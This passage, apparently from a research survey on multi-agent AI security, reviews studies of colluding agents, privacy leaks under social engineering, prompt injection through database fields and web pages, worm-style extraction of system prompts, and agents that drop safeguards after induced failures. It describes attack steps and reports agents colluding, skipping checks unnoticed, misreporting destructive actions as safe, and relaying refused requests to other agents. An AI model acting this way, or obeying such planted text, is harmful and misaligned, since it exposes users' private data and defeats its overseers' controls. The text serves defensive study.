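In another meeting-scheduling experiment with GPT-4.1-mini, *Colosseum* had several hostile agents repeat the same false claim about one victim, for example that the victim would be away all week. The more agents repeated the claim, the more the others believed it, but the group's total score changed comparatively little. When each hostile agent lied about a different victim, the total score fell further, though the false beliefs spread less. A campaign against one person may therefore be harder to detect from the total score than general sabotage, even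 if it is much worse for that person.

Regret can also miss harm, because it compares what agents got with what they could have got by choosing differently, given everyone else's choices. If the colluders leave a victim with no good options, the victim's regret is zero because no other choice would have helped. Comparing each agent's result with what it would have received in an honest run would measure the loss directly.

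In one *Colosseum* experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave a private channel to two agents whose ordinary instructions didn't tell them to collude. They compared the results with runs in which all the agents used one public channel. The pair's advantage over the other agents increased with the private channel for 11 of the 19 models tested. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because if the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall for each model, it would rise for 11 or more models about a third of the time. Even if the effect is real, secrecy might not be the cause, because the private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate.

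When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage increased for 15 of the 19 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. Across all 19 models, how collusive the agents' messages looked to a language model judge had little relationship to how much the colluders gained. Some agents planned to collude but didn't, while others gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious, so monitoring the messages can't replace measuring the results.

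### Unfair results without an attacker

A group of agents can also leak data or treat someone unfairly when every agent is honest. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most of them newer than those in *Terrarium*, on 90 scheduling tasks with no attacker. In each task, five agents with private calendars had to arrange five meetings one after another, each with three participants. Making room for a meeting often meant moving someone's existing commitment, which inconvenienced that person.

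The researchers measured how many meetings the agents arranged, how much avoidable cost they incurred, how unevenly that cost fell on them, and how much they learned about one another's calendars. The results confirm that a model can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. When every commitment cost the same to move, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest avoidable cost and spread it most evenly, but leaked the most calendar information. When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini leaked less than every other model except Llama 4 Maverick, but had the highest avoidable cost and spread it least evenly.

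Zou and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4 Mini's poor results partly to how rarely it mentioned its own costs or constraints (6.3% against 29.2% for the other models), which gave the other agents less information for sharing the burden fairly. It proposed slots about as often as the other models did. The instructions told all the agents not to share their cost functions, and GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed them more closely. Privacy doesn't have to make the result unfair, since in the same tests Llama 4 Maverick leaked the least and also had the lowest avoidable cost and the most even distribution.

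Zou and colleagues also ran conventional scheduling programs on the same tasks. One sent the organiser the full cost of every slot and arranged all the meetings. Another, on its strongest privacy setting, revealed nothing by the researchers' measure but arranged fewer than half. A defence that stops leaks by preventing agents from sharing information could damage the group's work as much as a saboteur, so tests of defences need to measure joint utility as well as leaks.

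*CalBench* assumes that agents report their costs truthfully. If B and C make allowances for whatever cost A states, A can get the afternoon meeting by exaggerating how inconvenient the morning would be, without claiming that slot 1 is impossible.

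## How agents are made to reveal private data

Experiments on how agents leak private data measure four things that are easy to confuse. If the data is the home address of the nurse's patient, they are:

- **Retrieval.** The nurse's agent looks up the address through its tools. The task may require this, and nobody else has learned anything yet.
- **Disclosure.** The agent passes the address to someone who isn't entitled to it, for example by posting it in the chat.
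- **Internal exposure.** The agent puts the address in a message to another of the hospital's own agents, which doesn't need it. No outsider has seen it.
- **Inference.** No agent states the address, but a thief works it out from several answers that each look harmless.

A safeguard against one of these attacks may not stop the others. For example, if software deletes addresses from the chat, the thief can still ask which bus the patient takes home and which pharmacy is closest.

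### Retrieving more than the task needs

Agents often collect private data they don't need, even when nobody is attacking them. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested this by giving ten models 1,182 ordinary office tasks. In one task, the agent needs two of a patient's blood test results. It can request only those two fields or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. Other tasks test whether the agent opens an unrelated file, loads years of records when it needs only today's, or reads a document marked confidential.

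Every model retrieved private data it didn't need in some tasks, from 6.8% of tasks for the small Llama-3.2-3B to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The most recent models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 20.6% and 48.2% of tasks, and newer models have since replaced both. Models that completed more tasks generally retrieved unneeded data more often, but GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 (85.7% against 86.5%) and retrieved unneeded data less than half as often.

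After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked a follow-up question aimed at a particular private detail. The models revealed it in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases. In an average of 13.0% of cases, the agent revealed the detail even though the test had not detected any unnecessary retrieval, so excess retrieval doesn't explain all of the leaks.

### Persuading an agent to post a record

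Farajidizaji and colleagues measured retrieval and disclosure separately in *SwarmLeak*, and added an attacker. They wrote 24 group-chat scenarios, covering 12 work situations in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. Each situation has one version where all the participants are equals and another where one of them leads the team. The agent under attack (the victim) can look up a record with five protected fields: a first name, a surname, a date of birth and two details specific to the job, such as a medical record number and a discharge address. Its instructions allow it to discuss the work but forbid it to post any of these fields.

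The attackers pose as colleagues and use one of seven strategies:

- **Urgency:** a blocked task has to be fixed quickly.
- **Routine handoff:** the next colleague needs the details to take over.
- **Verification:** the details would complete a check.
- **Reciprocity:** the attacker offers details from its own record first.
- **Task dependency:** the details are inputs to a shared piece of work.
- **Steered recommendation:** the attacker asks for advice and guides the victim towards suggesting that it post the details.
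- **Consistency trap:** the attacker gets the victim to recommend a check, then cites that advice as a reason to share what the check requires.

All seven give the victim a work-related reason to share the data, so a refusal can look like a failure to help. The attackers had to stay within the scenario, so unlike a real thief, they could not invent an emergency or claim authority their role didn't give them.

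The experiment mainly tested whether four attackers would do better than one. The four planned over a private channel, and another agent, the overseer, chose which of them acted next. The single attacker and the team each had 200,000 tokens per run, including the tokens the team used for planning and scheduling. GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, played all the attackers. Each of the 24 scenarios ran once with each of seven strategies, so the single attacker and the team each made 168 runs against each victim. A run ended at the first leak or when the tokens ran out.

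The study reports the share of runs in which the victim posted at least one of the five protected fields, the average share of those fields it posted, and the share of runs in which it retrieved any of them. Each cell below gives the result for one attacker, then for four.

| Victim | Runs with a leak | Fields leaked | Runs with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% / 98.2% | 85.4% / 68.1% | 100% / 99.4% |
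| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% / 95.2% | 91.9% / 74.2% | 100% / 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% / 44.6% | 37.7% / 24.6% | 95.2% / 79.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 64.3% / 46.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 9.5% / 10.1% |

The choice of victim model mattered far more than anything the attackers did. Size doesn't explain the ranking, because Muse Glimmer has a quarter as many parameters as GPT-OSS and never leaked. Age doesn't explain it either, because Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of the newest models in the test, was the most likely to leak. In one run, an attacker asked Nemotron to post all five fields so that they could be checked before a deadline, and it did so in its first reply. In another, Nemotron retrieved the record, kept the details out of its first two replies and posted all five fields in the third.

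Retrieval and disclosure need separate measures because an agent can retrieve protected data without leaking it. GLM 5.2 retrieved protected data in 64.3% of the 168 single-attacker runs but leaked it in only one. When an attacker suggested that it pull up the full record and compare it with two blocked referrals, GLM did so and wrote that it would report only whether there was a match. The agent was using its record properly, but a measure based on retrievals alone would have counted this as a failure.

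Even a yes or no answer can leak private information. An attacker who already suspects that a particular person is the patient can use a confirmed match to verify it. The study counted a leak only when the victim posted the protected value itself, and it didn't allow attackers to make up values to test. It also didn't score how well the victims did their jobs. Muse Glimmer rarely opened the record, which might reflect good judgement or might make it less useful to the nurse.

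### Why four attackers did no better than one

A single attacker did at least as well as the team against every victim. On GPT-OSS, it obtained a leak in 99 of 168 runs, compared with 75 for the team. If the two were equally effective and the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur about 1% of the time.

The token limit may explain the lower retrieval rates for GPT-OSS and GLM under team attack, so these results don't show that collusion is useless. Each time an attacker's model runs, it reprocesses the conversation so far, and those tokens count against the allowance again. A team that also plans in private and consults an overseer will use up its allowance faster and may send the victim fewer requests. An attacker with plenty of money wouldn't face the same limit.

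The single attacker also had an advantage in the half of the scenarios that included a team leader. It was always the leader, whereas three of the four colluding attackers were the leader's subordinates. All four colluding attackers also used the same strategy, and the rules barred the kind of invented audit that Microsoft Research's three false colleagues used to vouch for one another. One persistent attacker is still a reasonable starting point for testing an agent with limited resources.

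### What a 0.6% leak rate means after many attempts

A thief who fails can open a new chat and try again. If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

1 − 0.994ⁿ

This reaches 50% after about 115 attempts and 95% after about 500.

The 0.6% rate is uncertain because it comes from one leak in 168 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.015% to 3.3%, so an attacker might need as few as 20 attempts or as many as 4,600 for an even chance of a leak.

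Muse Glimmer's perfect score has similar limits. If its true leak rate were 0.9%, it would still get through 336 runs without a leak about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate near 0.9%. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak reaches 50% after about 77 attempts.

This assumes that the attempts are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. GLM's leak came from one combination of scenario and strategy (a steered recommendation), and Farajidizaji and colleagues ran each combination once. Perhaps GLM has a 0.6% chance of leaking in every combination. Or perhaps it always leaks in that one and never in the other 167, in which case an attacker who used that combination would succeed the first time, and repeating any other would never work. Either possibility would produce about one leak in 168 runs. To tell them apart, someone would have to run the same combination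 many times.

Repeated attempts can also attract attention. A hospital that logs requests should notice a colleague who opens 115 chats about the same patient. But a thief who will take any patient's record can approach 115 different agents once each, and no single target would see anything unusual.

### Private data in messages between agents

The *SwarmLeak* scenarios have a clear boundary because the attacker can see everything in the public chat. Many systems also have internal messages that users never see. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then gave its user a clean appointment confirmation.

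One benchmark uses 1,000 scenarios to measure how often agents leak private data. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task requires three. A coordinator agent delegates work to a second agent, and a leak is any private field the task doesn't require that appears in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory. Most leaks were paraphrases, so the count relies heavily on a language model judge.

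Across 4,979 runs, private data leaked through final answers 27.2% of the time, through shared memory 46.7% and through messages between the agents 68.8%. The five models were all from 2024 (two sizes of GPT-4o, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large), so these rates are out of date. But all five leaked more through internal messages than final answers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest rates for both (28.1% for messages and 3.3% for final answers).

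When a single agent did the same tasks, its final answers leaked private data in 43.2% of runs, more often than when two agents divided the work. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the more structured prompts in the two-agent version might explain the difference.

Checking only final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked private data. The paper's headline claim, that such checks miss 41.7% of violations, understates the problem. The 41.7% is the share of all runs in which the final answer was clean but an internal channel leaked, and only 68.9% of runs leaked at all.

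These figures mainly measure oversharing, in which agents share more data than the task needs. Oversharing may break data protection rules, but it is much milder than theft, and the study distinguishes it from a breach, in which an unauthorised party gets the data. It still matters to security because each extra copy gives an attacker another place to find the data, and an agent can reveal an address it never needed.

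*AgentLeak* also reports success rates between 78.9% and 82.9% for four families of attack, ranging from direct instructions to abuse of trust between agents. It cautions that the rates may be so similar because of a limit in the models' defences, or because most leaks were paraphrases, which are hard to prevent whatever the attack.

These rates also don't measure how much leakage the attacks cause. An attack counts as successful if any private field leaks through any channel, and agents overshared about as often when nobody attacked them. Internal messages leaked private data in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with weak attacks and 66.3% with strong ones. These figures don't support the study's claim that attacks push the risk well beyond the ordinary level.

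### When the recipient is the problem

Whether a message is a leak depends on who receives it. For example, a home-care coordinator needs a patient's address, but an agent that books meeting rooms does not. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (October 2026), Ogundoyin and Ikram tested for such leaks in 485 scenarios with no attacker. They kept the task and the private data the same but varied the number of agents, from two to ten, and how the agents were connected.

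Adding agents barely changed the share of scenarios in which any private data leaked, which stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but it did change where the data went. Protected data reached one of the added agents, which had no right to it, in up to 52.2% of cases. The paper compares this with 0% for the two-agent layout, but that layout has no added agents, so its figure is 0% by definition. The software framework that connected the agents had an even larger effect. With the same layout, leak rates differed by a factor of 150 between frameworks.

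If agents treat all sensitive data alike, they either leak too much or can't do their work. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that removing every sensitive value they could detect allowed only 20.5% of the disclosures recipients were entitled to. Deciding what to remove based on the recipient allowed 94.1%, with about the same leakage.

### Do agents copy one another's leaks?

*Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) put 2,533 agents on a simulated social network for 25 simulated days. Each agent's instructions contained roughly 97 private facts about the invented person it represented. The agents did not need to retrieve these facts, so the experiment tested only what they would post.

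The agents leaked private data in 1.8% of replies overall. The rate was 12.8% when the previous reply in the thread had leaked, compared with 1.6% when it had not. This eightfold difference is in the paper's abstract, but the introduction gives a factor of 5.1.

The topic of conversation could explain much of what the researchers call contagion. More than 16% of posts in the community for introductions leaked private data, compared with less than 2% in some technical communities. In a thread where everyone is introducing themselves, one leak would predict another even if the agents ignored each other. A fairer test would show agents the same thread with and without the leaking reply. The researchers did run controlled tests with planted posts that shared personal details, but the eightfold figure comes from the uncontrolled simulation. They also describe their leak counts as an upper bound,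 because a language model judged what was inappropriate to share.

### Getting round access control with someone else's request

In the attacks so far, the attacker talked directly to an agent that already had permission to see the data. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can steal data without talking to any agent that can read it.

One system has an orchestrator, an agent that queries a staff database and an agent that sends email. The database has a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The database agent can search the private table only for privileged users. For other users, the agent can't open that table or even learn that it exists, so they can't persuade it to reveal the contents.

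The attacker instead puts instructions in an ordinary text field of the public table, such as a department's name, and waits:

1. A privileged user asks a routine question, such as which department a colleague works in.
2. The database agent reads the field to answer it, and the attacker's text enters its context.
3. The agent follows the text and retrieves the Social Security numbers, which it may do because the current user is privileged.
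4. Its report tells the orchestrator that the numbers have to go to a certain address.
5. The orchestrator passes this on, and the email agent sends them.

The access control works as designed at every step. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but the attacker only has to leave text for the agent to read, whereas Hardy's customer had to run the compiler.

Naik and colleagues report how many user questions it takes, on average, to produce one successful theft. They tried ten versions of the planted text, five questions and three sizes of database. When the text didn't mention the private table's name, the results were:

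| Model | Questions per theft |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts |

Newer models have replaced all five. Knowing the private table's name and layout helped the attacker only slightly, and database size made no consistent difference.

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record also depended on how the attack tried to extract the data. In a version with no email agent, the planted text was an instruction to copy the private data into the public table. This worked on Claude between about once in 500 questions and once in 78, depending on the size of the database. The researchers suggest that Claude had been trained to avoid suspicious email addresses, but they didn't test this.

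Combining a strong model with a weak one helped against the attack only when the strong model read the database. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 running the other agents, the attack never worked in four of six tests, and needed 84 and 250 questions in the other two. With the roles reversed, it needed only 6 to 16 questions, not many more than the 4 to 9 it took when GPT-4.1-mini ran everything. GPT-4.1-mini had reworded the planted instruction, so Claude Sonnet 4, as the orchestrator, never received the suspicious original.

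The attacker doesn't have to repeat the attack, because staff trigger a new attempt each time their questions make the agent read the planted text. Naik and colleagues calculate that with a success rate of 1 in 500, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days if each person asks one question a day and every question makes the agent read the text. Five days is the average wait under these assumptions, and the chance of a theft within that time is about 63%. The 1 in 500 rate is also uncertain, because it is based on a single failure by o4-mini in 500 runs where the text named the private table.

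Limiting which addresses the email agent can send to would have stopped this version of the attack, because the attacker used an ordinary public email account, but it wouldn't have stopped the data from being copied into the public table.

### Stealing the system's own design

Sometimes the private data belongs to the developer. A company that sells a system of agents may have spent months on the agents' instructions, their tools and the order in which the agents work. A competitor who obtained all of this could copy the product, and an attacker could use it to plan a more precise attack on the system.

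Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to steal this information with nothing but the public interface. They could send a request to the first agent and read the last agent's answer, but see nothing in between. To steal an agent's instructions, three things have to happen. The request has to reach that agent, the agent has to reveal its instructions, and the later agents have to leave them intact:

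P(theft) = P(reach) × P(reveal) × P(survive)

Older methods for stealing prompts targeted one agent's instructions and did poorly against groups of agents. A newer attack borrows an idea from computer worms. Each agent receives text that asks it to add its own details in a set format and to pass everything on, including the request itself. The final answer then contains every agent's instructions. This works only if every agent complies, so if each of three agents has a 90% chance of complying, the theft succeeds about 73% of the time. Because models sometimes invent details, the attacker repeats the process with different wording and keeps what the answers have in common.

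The paper tested the attack on 810 generated systems of three to six agents for software, finance and medicine, and on some real applications. It reports average success rates of 87% for extracting agents' instructions and 92% for extracting the system's structure. On a stricter measure, which required the stolen text to contain the original word for word, the average was above 60%. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, dated from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because it followed the attack's copying instructions better.

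The attack depends on agents passing free text to one another. If the software accepted only a few fixed fields, such as a diagnosis code and a date, agents could not pass on the copied text. Many tasks need more than fixed fields, so developers would be wise to keep passwords and customer data out of their prompts, which may become public. The *OMNI-LEAK* results also suggest that keeping a system's design secret gives little protection by itself.

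### Working out a secret from harmless answers

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, study thefts in which no agent ever reveals a secret. Their example involves a customer called John. With made-up customer numbers, it works like this:

| Agent | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Who is customer 417? | John |
| Shop | What did customer 417 buy? | A blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test |
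| Insurance | Has customer 417 claimed for a heart condition? | No |

Each agent sees only its own row. Together, the answers suggest that John has no diagnosed heart condition but worries that he might have one. This inference could be wrong, since he might have bought the monitor for his mother, but an employer or insurer who believed it could still treat him worse.

The attacker can join the three answers mainly because the agents use the same customer number for John. If each agent used a different number, the attacker would need another way to match the answers, such as a date and a place.

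The researchers built 119 scenarios with both harmful and harmless questions that an agent could answer only by combining several sources. They gave the attacker, which ran on Qwen3-32B, a correct plan for which agents to ask and in what order. The results therefore show what a well-informed attacker could do, but a real attacker might never think of the right combination.

With no special defence, the attacker failed to learn the secret in 31.1% of harmful cases when the other agents ran on Qwen3-32B, 34.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.5% with GPT-5. The paper calls these cases blocked, which overstates how well the Qwen and Gemini agents resisted. Harmless questions to those agents failed exactly as often as harmful ones, so the agents showed no sign of telling the two apart. Some of the attackers may have failed because of their own mistakes.

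Patil and colleagues then had each agent reason about what the questioner might already know and want to find out. This stopped 88.8% to 96.6% of the harmful inferences, but success on harmless questions fell, for example from 65.9% to 52.9% with Gemini. In another defence, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers, and any agent could veto a reply. This stopped 86.5% to 89.9% of harmful inferences, and the agents answered 66.3% to 70.2% of harmless questions.

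Sharing histories makes sense, since an agent that knows only about its own conversation can't see a pattern that spans several. But sharing may not explain all of the benefit. When a single Qwen agent voted several times on each question and refused if any vote was against, it achieved almost the same balance between privacy and usefulness (78.7% against 78.4%). Pooling the histories also creates a new collection of private data. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

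### Is a confidentiality rule in the prompt enough?

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to keep private data private, but in *SwarmLeak* this often wasn't enough. GLM 5.2 and Muse Glimmer followed the rule in all but one of their 672 runs, which is the best evidence for this defence, but Nemotron and Qwen broke it almost every time. All the victims had the rule, so the study can't show how much it helped.

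Other studies compared agents with and without a privacy instruction:

| Study and model | What it counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, 2024 models | Leaks in final answers | 48% | 19% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, 2024 models | Leaks in internal channels | 31% | 29% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Tasks with unneeded retrieval | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks with unneeded retrieval | 48.2% | 36.5% |
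| Priyanshu and colleagues, GPT-5 | Leaking posts and replies | 2,296 | 482 |
| Priyanshu and colleagues, GPT-4o | Leaking posts and replies | 2,624 | 2,102 |

Telling agents to protect private information reduced leaks every time, but by very different amounts. It cut the number of posts that leaked private data by 79% for GPT-5 and 20% for GPT-4o, though part of the drop could come from agents posting less. The instruction made almost no difference to leaks in internal channels, perhaps because the agents don't think of their colleagues as outsiders.

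Labelling the data as confidential is no more reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that five of their ten models revealed more in cases where the private data carried a confidentiality warning, and only three revealed noticeably less. They conclude that warnings can backfire. But they didn't test the same cases with and without the warning, so the labelled cases may have been harder.

Rules against revealing private data are particularly weak against inference, because an attacker can combine answers that each follow the rule. When Patil and colleagues told each agent which combinations of facts were sensitive, the share of harmful inferences that were prevented rose by about five percentage points for Qwen and GPT-5 and didn't improve for Gemini.

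A prompt rule is therefore enough at most for some models, against direct requests, where an occasional leak is tolerable. A hospital can't tolerate many leaked addresses, and it can't retract an address after an agent posts it.

Software can enforce a rule more consistently than a model follows it. When El Yagoubi and colleagues had a program remove unneeded fields from internal messages and memory, leaks through those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. The hospital could also change what the agent retrieves. To find out why a referral failed, the nurse's agent may only need to know whether the address on the form matches the one on file. A tool that answered "match" or "no match" would let the agent do this without holding the address. The hospital would have to stop anyone from using the tool to find the address by repeated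 guessing.

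## How an agent's tools are turned against its owner

An agent that holds no private data can still be worth attacking for what it, or another agent in the system, can do. Suppose one of the hospital's agents only reads websites and reports to an orchestrator, which also directs an agent that can run code on the hospital's computers. The web-reading agent can do little harm by itself, but whoever writes the websites it reads may be able to get the other agent, through the orchestrator, to run code for them.

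Triedman and colleagues define control-flow hijacking as changing a system's sequence of actions so that it does something the attacker chose and the user's task didn't call for.

### A false error, step by step

The attack works through agents' status reports. Suppose the coordinator wants to know a home-care provider's opening hours.

1. The orchestrator sends the web agent to the provider's page.
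2. An attacker has filled the page with what looks like an error message. It claims that nobody can see the content until a certain program has run.
3. The web agent reports the error and passes on the supposed remedy.
4. The orchestrator treats this as a colleague's account of what went wrong, and changes its plan to get round the problem.
5. It asks the code agent to run the program. The code agent has permission to run programs and takes its orders from the orchestrator, so it does.

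The attacker's code is now running on the hospital's machine. The web agent described what it found, and the orchestrator tried to recover from a failure, which is part of its job. Triedman and colleagues call the third step laundering, because the orchestrator is more likely to trust a request relayed by another agent than the same request on a web page.

Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. In a hijacking, the user is the victim, and running a program isn't forbidden. Hijacking is closer to ordinary indirect prompt injection, but that works only if the model that reads the planted text obeys it. A hijacking can succeed even if that model only passes the text on to the orchestrator. One could still call this a relayed form of prompt injection, since the orchestrator follows the page's instructions. In practice, though, testing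 the web agent alone would not reveal the problem.

If the web agent could report failures only as fixed codes, such as "page unavailable", the false remedy could not reach the orchestrator. But the orchestrator would also lose details it sometimes needs to fix real errors.

### How often it worked in 2025

Triedman and colleagues tried the attack on three frameworks for building multi-agent systems (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) with four models, and ran each variant ten times. They planted the text in web pages and local files, and counted an attempt as successful if the system ran the attacker's code. They reported average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web attack, depending on the framework. Prompt injection templates from earlier research almost never worked on the same systems.

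The paper seems to have swapped AutoGen's web averages with its local-file averages. The web results for each model average about 67%, 70% and 77% for the three orchestrators, which doesn't match the printed web averages. The individual results are also imprecise. An attack that works in nine out of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

In a separate test on Crew AI, the attacker stole data from the user's environment in 3% to 65% of trials. In July 2025, Trail of Bits published *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, with working demonstrations of the same kind of hijacking.

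Some attacks succeeded even though one of the agents refused to take part or warned that the content looked harmful. A refusal ends the attempt when a user is talking to a single model, but an orchestrator treats it as another failed step. To finish the task, the orchestrator may reword the request or give it to another agent, which never sees the reason for the refusal. Stopping the whole task whenever any agent refuses would make the system safer against this, but a single overcautious agent could then block legitimate work.

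Newer models have replaced all four that Triedman and colleagues tested.

### Have newer models fixed it?

Newer models are much better at resisting planted instructions, including when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the tools for office, banking, chat and travel tasks among several sub-agents under an orchestrator, then planted instructions in the tools' output. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5.

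A low attack success rate can have other causes. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, which suggests it may have recognised the test or distrusted the whole setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell for only 2.1% of the attacks, but it also completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. GPT-5.5's result is more impressive because it completed 86.6% of the harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might still work.

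A false fix for an error is harder for agents to resist. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) asked agents to buy a product online and, if anything went wrong, to look for known fixes and apply them. The checkout always failed with a session error. The attacker had posted a fix on a forum that involved saving the user's login session details and uploading them to a "validation" site. Anyone who has those details can act as the logged-in user.

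A single agent with all the tools and a group of specialist agents were given the same task. The table shows how often the attacker received the session details in 36 runs per cell.

| Model | Single agent | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

For Sonnet 4.6, the difference between the single agent and the group is far too large to be chance. Malla and Siby think the group lost track of what it was handling. The file agent that saved the session details no longer had that context when another agent asked it to upload the file, so the upload looked routine. The difference for GPT-5.4 could be chance. GPT-5.2 did better in a group, but apparently because its agents malfunctioned. Of the 26 failed attacks on groups of GPT agents, 22 failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a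 tool.

The user had told the agents to apply fixes from the internet, which made the attacker's job easier, though people do give agents instructions like that. When Malla and Siby added security warnings to the agents' instructions, the attack stopped working on Sonnet 4.6 in both arrangements but worked about as well as before on the GPT-5.2 group.

All the models in these two studies have successors, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. The contrast between the two kinds of attack may hold for longer. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, also found that explicit instructions to automated readers failed everywhere they tried them, on systems that ran models as recent as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The attacks that worked looked like ordinary records and contained no requests.

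### Causing a real error

An attacker may be able to exploit an agent without planting any text, by disrupting a service the agent relies on. Suppose the hospital's agent has to confirm a patient's consent before it sends records to a provider. If an attacker floods the consent service with requests, the check fails, and the agent has to decide whether to wait, find another way to confirm consent or send the records anyway.

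In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks that each required a safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a report before uploading it. When the researchers made the safeguard itself fail, the agents continued without it in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). When the researchers made tools fail at random, the agents continued without the safeguard in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%). Part of the difference arises because the targeted failures were more likely to affect the run at all.

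The agents skipped a safeguard in 33.5% of runs even without an induced failure. GPT-4.1 mini often ignored the safeguards from the start, but DeepSeek Flash kept them in all 36 of its runs with a targeted failure. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025.

Agents still finished the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped a safeguard after a failure, so a user who looked only at the result would have seen nothing wrong. Clearer error messages didn't reliably stop agents from dropping safeguards. In a follow-up with four of the models, agents planned unprotected actions in 68 runs after a verification tool correctly reported that the check had not succeeded.

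These were single agents, but an orchestrator faces the same decision whenever a sub-agent reports that a check has failed. Software can take that decision away from the agent by blocking the final action until the check succeeds. In Ma and colleagues' tests, no agent got past such a block in 576 runs, but the block also stopped some legitimate work. When the safeguards failed, GPT-4o mini finished 26% of its tasks if the software just blocked it, and 64% if the software also told it which safe alternatives were available.

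A false report of success can do damage too. In one run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a user asked for more disk space, and the orchestrator gave the whole job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent ran a cleanup script that offered a "safe mode" but contained destructive commands. The script deleted a store of downloaded software packages and reported recovering 476 MB. The orchestrator neither inspected the script nor had anyone check the sub-agent's report before accepting it. Developers can usually download such packages again, but the orchestrator would have had no more warning if the script had deleted something irreplaceable.

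### Borrowing a more powerful agent

An attacker who can reach only a weak agent may be able to use it to bring in a stronger one. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated this in Now Assist, a set of AI agents from the business software company ServiceNow.

Now Assist agents can find and call on one another when they can't finish a job alone. Costello set up one agent that reads and categorises support tickets and another that can create and change records. Only an administrator could use them. He then made an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.

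When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, the agent read the instructions and got the second agent to help. The two agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give a malicious user administrator rights.

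The agents could open the confidential ticket because they ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started them, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. The first agent's job was only to read and summarise, so the attacker needed the second agent's tools to get the contents out.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello seems to agree, since The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) quotes him saying "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". By default, ServiceNow put agents that shared a channel on the same team and let them find one another. Costello recommends putting agents with different tasks on separate teams, and requiring a person's approval before an agent changes records or sends email. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has an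 interest in the problem, but neither of the settings he recommends requires that product. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but gives no success rate.

Malla and Siby tested a similar attack on passwords. In their system, only the credential manager agent could open the user's saved passwords. An email led the shopping agent to a fake Amazon login page at a different web address, and the shopping agent asked the credential manager to log in. With GPT-5.4, the attacker obtained the password in 25 of 36 runs, compared with 4 of 36 when a single agent did everything. With the other three models, the attacker obtained it at least 92% of the time in either arrangement, so dividing the work made a clear difference only for GPT-5.4.

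Giving the passwords to a dedicated agent helps only if that agent checks what other agents ask it to do. Browsers' password managers normally offer a saved password only on the site it belongs to. A credential tool with the same rule would not have filled in the Amazon password on the fake page, whichever model was using it.

### Attacking the agents that test security

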